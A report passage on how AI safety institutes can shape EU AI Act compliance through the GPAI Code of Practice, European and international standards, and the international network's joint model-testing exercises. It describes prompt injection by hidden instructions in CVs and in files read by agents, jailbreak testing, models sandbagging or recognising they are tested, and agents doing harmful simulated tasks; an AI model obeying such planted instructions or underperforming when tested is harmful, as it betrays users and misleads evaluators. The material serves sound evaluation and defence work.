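Nine of the thirteen experts were responsible for the safety and security chapter. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the six vice-chairs, had helped to found the UK institute, and Bengio was also leading the International AI Safety Report, for which the institute provided the secretariat.

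The institutes could take part only as observers. The AI Office invited public bodies "from all over the world" that worked on the risks of general-purpose models to observe the plenary. The Commission did not name them, but they probably included safety institutes, since few other public bodies do this work. Both observers and participants could send written comments on the text, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An institute could therefore comment on early drafts, which it could not do in JTC 21 without access through a standards body.

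### Where the safety chapter meets the institutes' work

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed this would mean 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory writes a framework for managing the risks of its models, carries out a full assessment before releasing a model, and sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. Companies set their own levels of risk and have to justify them, and the chapter lists no compulsory tests or pass marks.

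#### Risk identification

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The drafters chose these based partly on "international approaches", which Article 56 of the Act required them to take into account. The list overlaps heavily with what the institutes test for.

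Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and, in doing so, consider relevant information from the AI Office, its panel of independent scientists and any initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes" that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. This is the chapter's only mention of the institutes. By endorsing the network, the AI Office could oblige signatories to consider its warnings about a new risk without amending the code. The AI Office is not known to have done so. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, nevertheless included the network as a source of information in a sample framework for companies.

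#### Model evaluations

Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the chapter's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. They must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test environment. Evaluators have to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's abilities, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time for the evaluation. The chapter gives 20 business days as appropriate in most cases.

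The institutes may influence the code most through its "state of the art" requirement. If the UK institute publishes a clearly better test for hacking ability, a company that keeps using an older one may no longer meet its commitment. A major improvement in evaluation methods can also oblige a company to update the Model Report for a model already on the market, if the improvement undermines the original case for release. An institute can therefore change what a company must do to comply with the code without sitting on any European committee. The AI Office would still have to agree that the new method had become the state of the art, and a company could dispute that.

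#### Independent external evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, sound information security and no financial or managerial dependence on the company. These conditions do not exclude government bodies or bodies based outside the EU, so the UK or US institute could fill the role.

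The company must attach any available reports by these evaluators to its Model Report, but only as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. An institute and a developer could therefore agree in advance to keep the institute's findings out of the Model Report, which might matter to both if the AI Office could later use them in enforcement. Signatories may also redact a Model Report where national security law requires it, which could well cover, for example, an American institute's tests of models for nuclear weapons risks.

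After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

#### Incident reports

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

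| Harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. National authorities in the EU receive the reports where relevant. The chapter does not provide for sending them to a foreign institute, and the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the AI Office receives. An institute that wants to learn from an incident at an American developer has to ask the developer or hope that the AI Office can share something.

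### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The list was shorter by September 2026, when the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 full signatories and one company that had signed only in part.

| Position | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
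| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta has to do so for all its duties. It argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, while the Commission's position is that the code adds no obligations at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, found that the safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice. That finding does not settle the dispute, because the Act itself may demand more than companies were doing.

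No Chinese developer appears on the list of signatories. The coverage is still good for the institutes, since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted the safety chapter. A test that the AI Office recognises under the code would therefore matter to most of the leading American developers.

### The code as a meeting point

The code arguably suits cooperation with the institutes better than harmonised standards do, because the AI Office has far more control over it. The Office picked the drafters and chairs the Signatory Taskforce, in which the companies discuss how to apply the text. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 at which the Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. These let a company go further than it otherwise would because a competitor has released something unsafe. The Office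 told the signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

The Commission can also add detail through publications. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of who inside a company should answer for systemic risk, with a checklist. It could do the same for evaluation methods, using an AI safety institute's work, without needing a vote in CEN or CENELEC.

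Another advantage is that the code was quick to draft. The experts produced it in under a year, whereas it took 41 months to get from the first request for standards to the first cited standard. Nobody has yet shown that the code can be updated as quickly. The Commission has promised to review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter asked for a fixed schedule of updates and, in very rare cases, emergency changes that could take effect at once. The Commission said only that the AI Office might propose a streamlined process.

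Some signatories could also leave the code if it is revised. A company that dislikes a new testing requirement can decline to follow it and try to show compliance in another way. This gives the largest developers some bargaining power over the text, much as they have in a standards committee.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can do with its influence. In the same statement, the chairs called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit and recommended following the UK institute's approach to recruiting them, using headhunters, higher pay and faster hiring. They also urged the Office to be much more active internationally, since the Model Reports would give it unique information about how companies manage risk.

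The chairs hoped the chapter could be a starting point for global standards. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* has since presented the code abroad as a step towards a global standard, and Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* summarises a session at the 2026 AI summit in India that treated it as a shared standard for international cooperation. Neither source shows that a foreign institute has adopted the code. The American administration criticised it in 2025, which makes it awkward for the US institute to endorse.

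The code's weaker legal effect is a drawback mostly for companies. An AI safety institute loses little, and may even find it easier to contribute to a voluntary code than to a standard with legal force, because its relations with developers depend on it not being a regulator.

Accountability is the harder problem because thirteen experts wrote the code, the AI Office appointed them, and the Commission and the Board judged it adequate. Each can blame the others if the content is wrong. In spring 2025 seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen to complain that, in the third draft, assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final chapter requires companies to consider such risks when they look for systemic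 ones, but the compulsory list includes them only where manipulation is involved.

The Parliament had no formal way to force a change to the code. It can object to a harmonised standard after citation, but Article 56 contains no similar procedure for a code. The Digital Omnibus weakened control further by removing the only step at which a committee of member states would have voted. However, the code's drafters published successive drafts, so outsiders could see what was changing, whereas JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential.

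For now, the institutes can influence testing better through the code than through standards. The code's open-ended reference to the state of the art means a new method can qualify soon after it appears, and there is no competing standard. But any influence the institutes gain this way depends on how the AI Office interprets the code, and it has little political authority behind it.

### From code to standard

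The Act treats the code as temporary. Once a harmonised standard covers the same duties, companies can no longer rely on the code for them. The standards bodies would take over the drafting, and the AI Office would lose its central role.

The standards committee could use the code as its starting point, and the Commission seems to expect something like this, since it wants to test the code first. But the committee could change or drop any clause. For instance, it might replace "state of the art" with a fixed list of methods, which would give companies more certainty but make it harder for a safety institute's newer test to qualify.

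International standards could arrive before European ones. Under the chapter's preamble, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so an international standard for evaluating models could become useful in Europe before the Commission has requested a European one. An institute that wants its methods to stay in use after the code is gone has reason to take them to the standards bodies now.

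## How foreign institutes can enter European standard-setting

No safety institute has its own seat or vote in JTC 21, because the committee's members are national standards bodies. An institute outside the EU that wants its method in a European standard can work through one of those bodies, through the international standards organisations or through an organisation the committee has admitted as a liaison. It can also publish the method and hope the drafters use it.

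| Route | Who may speak | Who votes | Open to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National member of CEN and CENELEC | Experts from all 34 member countries | All members, but those from the EU, Iceland and Norway have the last word | UK institute, through the British member |
| International committee SC 42 | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, with one vote each; Europe then decides separately whether to adopt the text | UK and US institutes, through their national bodies |
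| Liaison organisation | Its representatives | It has no vote | International and European organisations, so hardly a single institute |
| Published work | Nobody has to attend | The institute has no vote | Any institute |

### The British seat in CEN and CENELEC

The British Standards Institution (BSI) kept its place in CEN and CENELEC when the UK left the EU. In June 2021 their general assemblies created a category of full membership for it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC General Assemblies agreed new governance arrangements* (2021). SATRA's *BSI continues its membership of CEN and CENELEC* reports that BSI then passed an audit and the members confirmed its position on 25 November.

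BSI can send experts to working groups, comment on drafts and vote. In return it has to adopt European standards unchanged and withdraw any British ones that conflict with them. It can therefore end up publishing standards written for an EU law that does not apply in Britain, which gives the British government a reason to care what they contain.

On the AI Act standards, though, BSI's vote counts for little. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), which has applied since 9 July 2023, covers three kinds of decision on standards that the Commission has requested:

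- accepting or refusing the request
- accepting new work items needed to fulfil it
- adopting, revising or withdrawing a standard

These decisions must be "taken exclusively by representatives of the national standardisation bodies". The operative paragraph does not mention the EU or the European Economic Area (EEA), but in EU law a "national standardisation body" is one that a member state has notified to the Commission. Recital 7 explains that bodies from other countries may take part but should not be able to prevent a decision that the EU and EEA bodies support. The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule, so CEN and CENELEC had little choice but to comply.

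They did so by counting votes twice. CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023) explains that each ballot now shows one result for all members and another for the EEA members alone. If the results differ, the EEA members make the final decision. CEN-CENELEC's training slides, *Measures to comply with new EU Reg. 2022/2480 amending EU Reg. 1025/2012* (2023), list 29 EEA members, one for each EU country plus Iceland and Norway. According to the slides, a ballot with differing results is "pending", and the technical committee has two weeks to discuss it before it goes to the technical boards, which manage the work of CEN and CENELEC. If the boards cannot reach consensus, their EEA members hold a weighted vote.

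BSI and the other four non-EEA members can therefore delay a standard but not block it. The delay could matter only if their votes changed the overall result of the public enquiry, leaving it pending. The slides advise committees not to skip the formal vote in that case, and skipping it is one of the emergency measures meant to speed up the AI standards. However, the emergency measures may override this older advice.

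An institute can probably achieve more in the working groups, long before any vote. These groups try to reach consensus, and an expert who brings a tested method and good data can strongly influence a draft.

The United States has no member in CEN or CENELEC. American companies can join national standards bodies through their European subsidiaries, but the US institute has none.

### Through ISO and IEC

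The US institute's better route is SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country takes part through one national body, BSI for the UK and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the US. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, counted 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024. Every jurisdiction with a safety institute was a participating member except the EU, whose countries take part separately, so the AI Office has no vote in SC 42 either.

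This work is connected to Europe by two agreements, the Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between IEC and CENELEC. They are meant to keep the international and European bodies from writing the same standard twice. The two sides can exchange drafts, agree on which will lead a project, and vote on the same text in parallel. Europe can also adopt an international standard after it is finished, as it did in 2023 with ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI terms.

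A text adopted in this way can support the AI Act only if it has a European annex showing which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC extended the EEA members' final say to changes in that annex after the formal vote. If the international text does not fit, Europe can modify it or write its own. The technical boards can also start a European project if the Commission's request relies on an international standard that ISO and IEC never begin.

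### Why Europe did not use ISO/IEC 42001

Article 40(3) of the AI Act requires participants in standardisation to contribute to global cooperation and to take into account existing international AI standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". They must consider these standards but need not adopt them. World trade rules are somewhat stricter, requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aims.

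ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission ruled out for Article 17, dates from December 2023 and describes how any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI should manage it. The organisation sets its own objectives, identifies the risks to them and chooses suitable controls. Like other ISO management standards, it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. The AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

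Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells a CV-sorting tool might decide that its main risks are losing customers and missing a release date, and manage both very well. It should also consider the tool's effects on applicants, but it has a lot of freedom to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The Act does not let the company set that level according to its business goals.

EN 18286, by contrast, is designed around the AI Act. Its full title ends with "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", and according to the standardisation website StandICT.eu, it is meant to help organisations meet the regulatory requirements that apply to them. It is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 also covers companies that only use AI. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its procedures for EN 18286, but the certificate does not give it a presumption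 of conformity with the AI Act.

This problem affects some kinds of standard more than others. A formula for calculating an error rate works the same way whatever a company's objectives are, so Europe could adopt an international standard for it fairly easily. The disagreement is over which errors matter and how many are acceptable. An institute that keeps its measurement method separate from its proposed pass mark therefore has a better chance of getting at least the method accepted.

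### Liaisons and published work

European and international organisations can apply to become liaisons to a committee. Liaisons can attend meetings, read drafts and propose text, but cannot vote. The status is meant for organisations with members in several countries, so an institute that belongs to one government is a poor fit. The international network of institutes would be a better candidate, though it is not known to have applied to JTC 21.

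Publishing a method is easier, since it requires no one's permission, and standards can then refer to it. Standards have explicitly referred to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by the US standards agency NIST, according to NIST's webinar slides *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). NIST has also published tables that match the framework's provisions with those of other frameworks and standards.

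A British government text came closer to European standard-setting, becoming the basis for a European specification within about three months. The government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, issued a technical specification based on it in April. However, the code came from the science ministry and the national cyber security agency, not the UK institute, and ETSI is not one of the bodies writing the standards requested under the AI Act.

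The institute loses control over a method once drafters take it up. They may shorten a test or drop the hardest part, and the institute may not find out until the public enquiry. They would also probably copy the procedure into the standard instead of linking to the institute's website. If the standard pointed to a test that the institute could change at any time, a foreign government body could in practice change what European companies must do to get the presumption of conformity.

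### Free access and copyright

Standards bodies sell their standards, and most of the large ones depend on the income. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profits challenged this arrangement. They had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

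The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 and annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose the standards. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires.

The judgment left copyright in place. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to follow the Advocate General's proposal to exclude harmonised standards from copyright, according to Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024). They argued that access to a document does not include a right to reproduce it. The non-profits' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). They thought that national bodies could no longer sell documents that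 the Commission had to hand out free. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, considered it still open whether the EU must publish the full standards in the Official Journal and whether copyright in them survives.

The judgment also affects ISO and IEC. If Europe adopts one of their standards and the Commission cites it, anyone can ask the Commission for a free copy of a text that they sell worldwide. On 6 December 2024 the two organisations sued the Commission. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists their complaints, which include that the Commission failed to consult them, did not assess whether the public interest in disclosure covers international standards as well as harmonised ones, and should have considered the possible harm to international relations. As of December 2026, the General Court is not known to have ruled.

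If ISO and IEC lose, they may become less willing to let Europe adopt their texts. IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, has warned that European and international standards could drift apart as a result. This split, if it happened, would hurt the US institute most, because SC 42 is its main way into the European system. The academic article *Is it really all about the money* predicts profound consequences for the European standards organisations, which fund their work through sales.

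Copyright also prevents JTC 21 from copying long passages of an ISO standard into its own without permission, even if the Commission has to give the public a copy of the ISO standard. Copyright protects the wording but not the method, so drafters may describe the same test in their own words. An institute can remove the problem by publishing its method under an open licence. Institutes do not rely on selling standards for income, which Fort considers a reason to involve them more.

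### Fort's three options

Fort asked how the institutes could contribute to international safety standards and compared three groups of countries that might write them. The first is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an agreement on AI safety that the EU and ten countries, including the US and the UK, reached at a summit in May 2024. The second adds China. The third is the current members of SC 42.

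| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most advanced models |
| US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

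The ratings are Fort's own judgments. A small group of similar countries could agree quickly and revise its standards often, but others might see the results as rules written by rich countries for everyone else. SC 42 has broader support, but it works slowly and usually revises its standards only every five years. Fort gives it a low rating for expertise because its members are general standards bodies that rely on people from their own countries for knowledge of AI, and many of those people work for companies.

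Fort recommends using all three groups in parallel, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. The Seoul signatories could, for example, write a standard through the international network and later submit it to SC 42. Working within SC 42 would be the easiest to start, because the institutes could advise their national bodies or get one of their own experts nominated to a working group. Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff for the more ambitious options. Fort singles out the UK institute, which had no formal role in standards.

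Fort's proposal does not fit the AI Office well. Fort counts the EU among the Seoul signatories and expects its "AISI-like" institution to help write the signatories' standards. But a standard agreed by the institutes would have no legal effect under the AI Act unless CEN and CENELEC adopted it and the Commission cited it. The first group's standards could be more useful under the code of practice, which lets companies set their own safety thresholds.

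### What NIST has done since

The United States has been active in SC 42, but mostly through a different part of NIST from the one that tests advanced models. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory handles the standards work, according to the agency's slides from March 2026. An AI Office official who wants to discuss a draft standard with the Americans may therefore need to speak to the laboratory rather than the part of NIST that tests models.

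The slides list more than a dozen projects to which NIST contributes. Several are close to the institutes' work:

- ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, with two parts on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- ISO/IEC 25568, on the risks of generative AI
- ISO/IEC 25870, a common data format for reports of AI incidents, for which NIST supplies an editor
- ISO/IEC 42007, on schemes for checking that AI meets a standard

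The AI Office could use the incident format fairly soon, since companies that have signed the code of practice already have to send the office incident reports. If other countries used the same format, companies could prepare one report for several authorities.

NIST has no more formal power in this process than other American participants. It describes government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many, which fits the American preference for industry-led standards.

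NIST's most original contribution is its "zero drafts" project, launched in March 2025. Standards committees often begin with little more than a proposal and an outline. NIST instead collects public comments, writes a nearly complete text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point that the committee can change. NIST hopes this will speed up the work and bring in people who would never join a committee.

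The pilot has been slow. NIST released its first draft, on public documentation for AI models and datasets, in July 2026, sixteen months after the launch. Comments were open until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The other pilot topic, testing and evaluation, was still at the outline stage at the end of July. Neither text had yet gone to a standards body.

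The testing draft matters most to the institutes, but it will not contain specific test methods. NIST plans a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements and objectives. Such a framework could be easier to agree on internationally but harder to use in Europe, for much the same reason as ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission has asked for criteria that an outsider can verify, and a framework that lets each company choose its own would not provide them.

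The UK institute has no known official role in JTC 21 or SC 42. Some of its staff may take part through BSI, though outsiders could not tell from JTC 21's membership list.

### A possible new route

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 standardisation regulation. It wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Other standards organisations could contribute technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission could also make more use of outside technical specifications, under certain conditions, and accept interim documents before a full standard is ready.

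*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open-source organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, goes further, describing a proposal under which the Commission could send its requests directly to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Testing advanced AI is highly specialised standards work, so the proposal could open a shorter route for the institutes' methods. But a safety institute is not a standards organisation, so it would probably have to work with one that qualifies.

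The proposal would also create free repositories for standards developed under EU law, which would settle part of the dispute over access. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists this dispute, and its effect on the use of international standards, among the problems behind the revision. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and supports the proposal.

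It is unclear how welcome foreign contributions would be. Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industry, presented the reform as a way for Europe to set the rules "rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the 2012 regulation continues to apply.

### A hypothetical test on its way to Europe

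Suppose that in January 2027 the UK institute finishes a test for recruitment tools built on language models. An applicant can hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, that tells the model to rank that CV first. The test runs 1,000 CVs through a tool twice, the second time with hidden instructions in 100 of them, and counts how many of the 100 move up. The institute wants the test in the European cybersecurity standard because Article 15 requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail.

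A British AI safety institute that wants its test included in a European standard would start by sending staff to BSI's AI committee. A software company on the committee might object that the test is expensive. If the committee agrees, the institute cannot take the test further through BSI. Otherwise, BSI sends one of the institute's experts to the JTC 21 working group, which may already have finished its draft. Adding a test late could require another round of comments, and with high-risk rules due in December 2027, the group might prefer to leave it for the next revision. Even if the group adds the test, the EEA members can still reject the standard, regardless of BSI's position.

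The institute could also ask BSI to propose the test for the ISO/IEC series on AI testing. The proposal would need support from countries with very different views on regulation. One likely result is a compromise that advises companies to "consider" testing for hidden instructions, without specifying how. JTC 21 could make little use of such advice. Even a precise international text would probably arrive after the high-risk rules have started to apply, and the dispute over free access might make ISO and IEC reluctant to let Europe adopt it.

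A liaison organisation might agree to present the test to JTC 21, if its own priorities leave time for it. Publishing the test and the code for running it would be quicker for the institute. A Dutch researcher on the committee might propose it the following week. But the working group could cut the number of altered CVs from 100 to 10, which would make the result much less reliable, and nobody from the institute would be there to object. The institute could still comment through BSI during the public enquiry.

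The test also needs a pass mark. The institute can measure how many of the 100 altered CVs a tool promotes, but whether 7 is acceptable depends on how much unfairness the law allows. If the working group cannot agree on a number, the standard might require companies to run the test but let them set their own limit. The Commission's reviewers could then advise against citing the standard.

The reviewers might raise a harder objection, that publishing the test material would make the test unreliable. Testers often keep their exact material secret so that developers cannot train a model to recognise it. But a harmonised standard has to be reproducible, and since the Court's ruling anyone can ask to read it. If the standard listed the 100 hidden instructions, developers could block those sentences and leave their models vulnerable to others. The institute would have to replace its fixed list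 with a procedure for generating new instructions, and show that two laboratories using that procedure get similar results.

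## Joint testing in the international network

The AI Office has done most of its known hands-on work with the safety institutes through the international network. The network's members ran three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, and have since written shared guidance on how to evaluate AI models. They used the exercises mainly to study the tests themselves, and found that careful institutes can give the same model quite different scores.

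### Members, name and meetings

The US institute founded the network, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU, which the AI Office represents. France therefore has its own seat and is also represented through the EU.

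The San Francisco meeting had three tracks, on AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. For the third, the AI Office worked with the UK to coordinate a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) lists six qualities of a good assessment from the statement, including transparency, a comprehensive scope and reproducibility. The joint statement is the clearest case of the AI Office leading work on a text in the network.

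The members have since met in Paris, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul. At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, which the US institute hosted, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The British and American governments had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The UK also became the network's coordinator for 2026.

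### Who tested what

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the exercises, based on the published reports.

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results presented | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Main subject | Maths, reading, languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks; cybersecurity |
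| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other members that ran models | None recorded | Australia | AI Office, Australia, France, South Korea |
| AI Office's part | None recorded | Discussion and analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests and analysed results |

No later joint exercise was found, so the most recent known one is more than sixteen months old. The reports describe the leaders' work in more detail, so they may understate what some members did.

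### The pilot: one model, three scores

In the autumn of 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the US institute ran it. The maths and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes wanted to try out testing together.

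The three institutes' first results on the maths problems were more than five percentage points apart, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. They shared their code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in their limits on output length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

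The gap on SQuAD2.0 came from deliberate choices. The scores below are from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model's answer includes.

| Institute | Examples shown | Instructions | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
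| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The US institute had spent extra time improving its instructions for this benchmark. Its score is probably closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one to what an ordinary user would get.

If a regulation required a score of 80, the model would pass at the US institute and fail at the other two, even though no institute had made a mistake. Readers could not detect this problem from the margins of error, which are far smaller than the gaps between the institutes' scores. A usable rule would have to specify the instructions and examples as well as the required score, or at least whether the score should reflect the model's best or typical performance.

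### The multilingual exercise: translation and graders

Developers test their safeguards mostly in English. In the exercise they presented in Paris in February 2025, the network's members checked whether the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, also worked in nine other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing environment changed the results.

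Another AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked the grades in their own languages. On average, the human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models.

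The AI grader and the humans disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, and Telugu, at 15.0 percent. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and mentioned possible legal problems. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it seemed to help with the plan.

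Translating a prompt accurately did not always preserve the test. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped a user there would not have been helping with an infringement.

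The UK led a smaller cybersecurity strand. The strand's benchmarks included Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, according to the South Korean institute, Korea AISI. The members used Cybench again five months later.

### The agent exercise of July 2025

Every member of the network except the US took part in testing agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as email or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) covers two strands of this testing, which used different models and tasks.

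#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The strand tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that no real bank accounts were at risk. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

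The larger model, A, behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one, B, in 14 to 35 percent. In the multilingual exercise, which had tested only conversation, the highest scores were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

The test itself may have caused some of the failures. In at least seven English tasks, an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. One invented an identity for a social security application and called it "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". This was counted as a failure, but the agent might have behaved differently with a real application form.

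Two other AI models acted as graders. One disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The graders were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both graders classed the request as harmless. France tried simpler instructions for the grader. The original ones had made it work out the type of task, which the testers already knew.

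#### Cybersecurity

The UK led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's contribution as "deep technical expertise" on evaluating general-purpose models.

The testers used 40 professional-level puzzles from Cybench and 79 from another benchmark, InterCode. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking a code. The US institute supplied the software for running Cybench but was not otherwise involved.

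The AI Office, Australia and the UK first ran the same baseline test on two open models, E and F, to make sure their set-ups matched. Each agent had ten attempts at every puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. The three members then changed one setting at a time.

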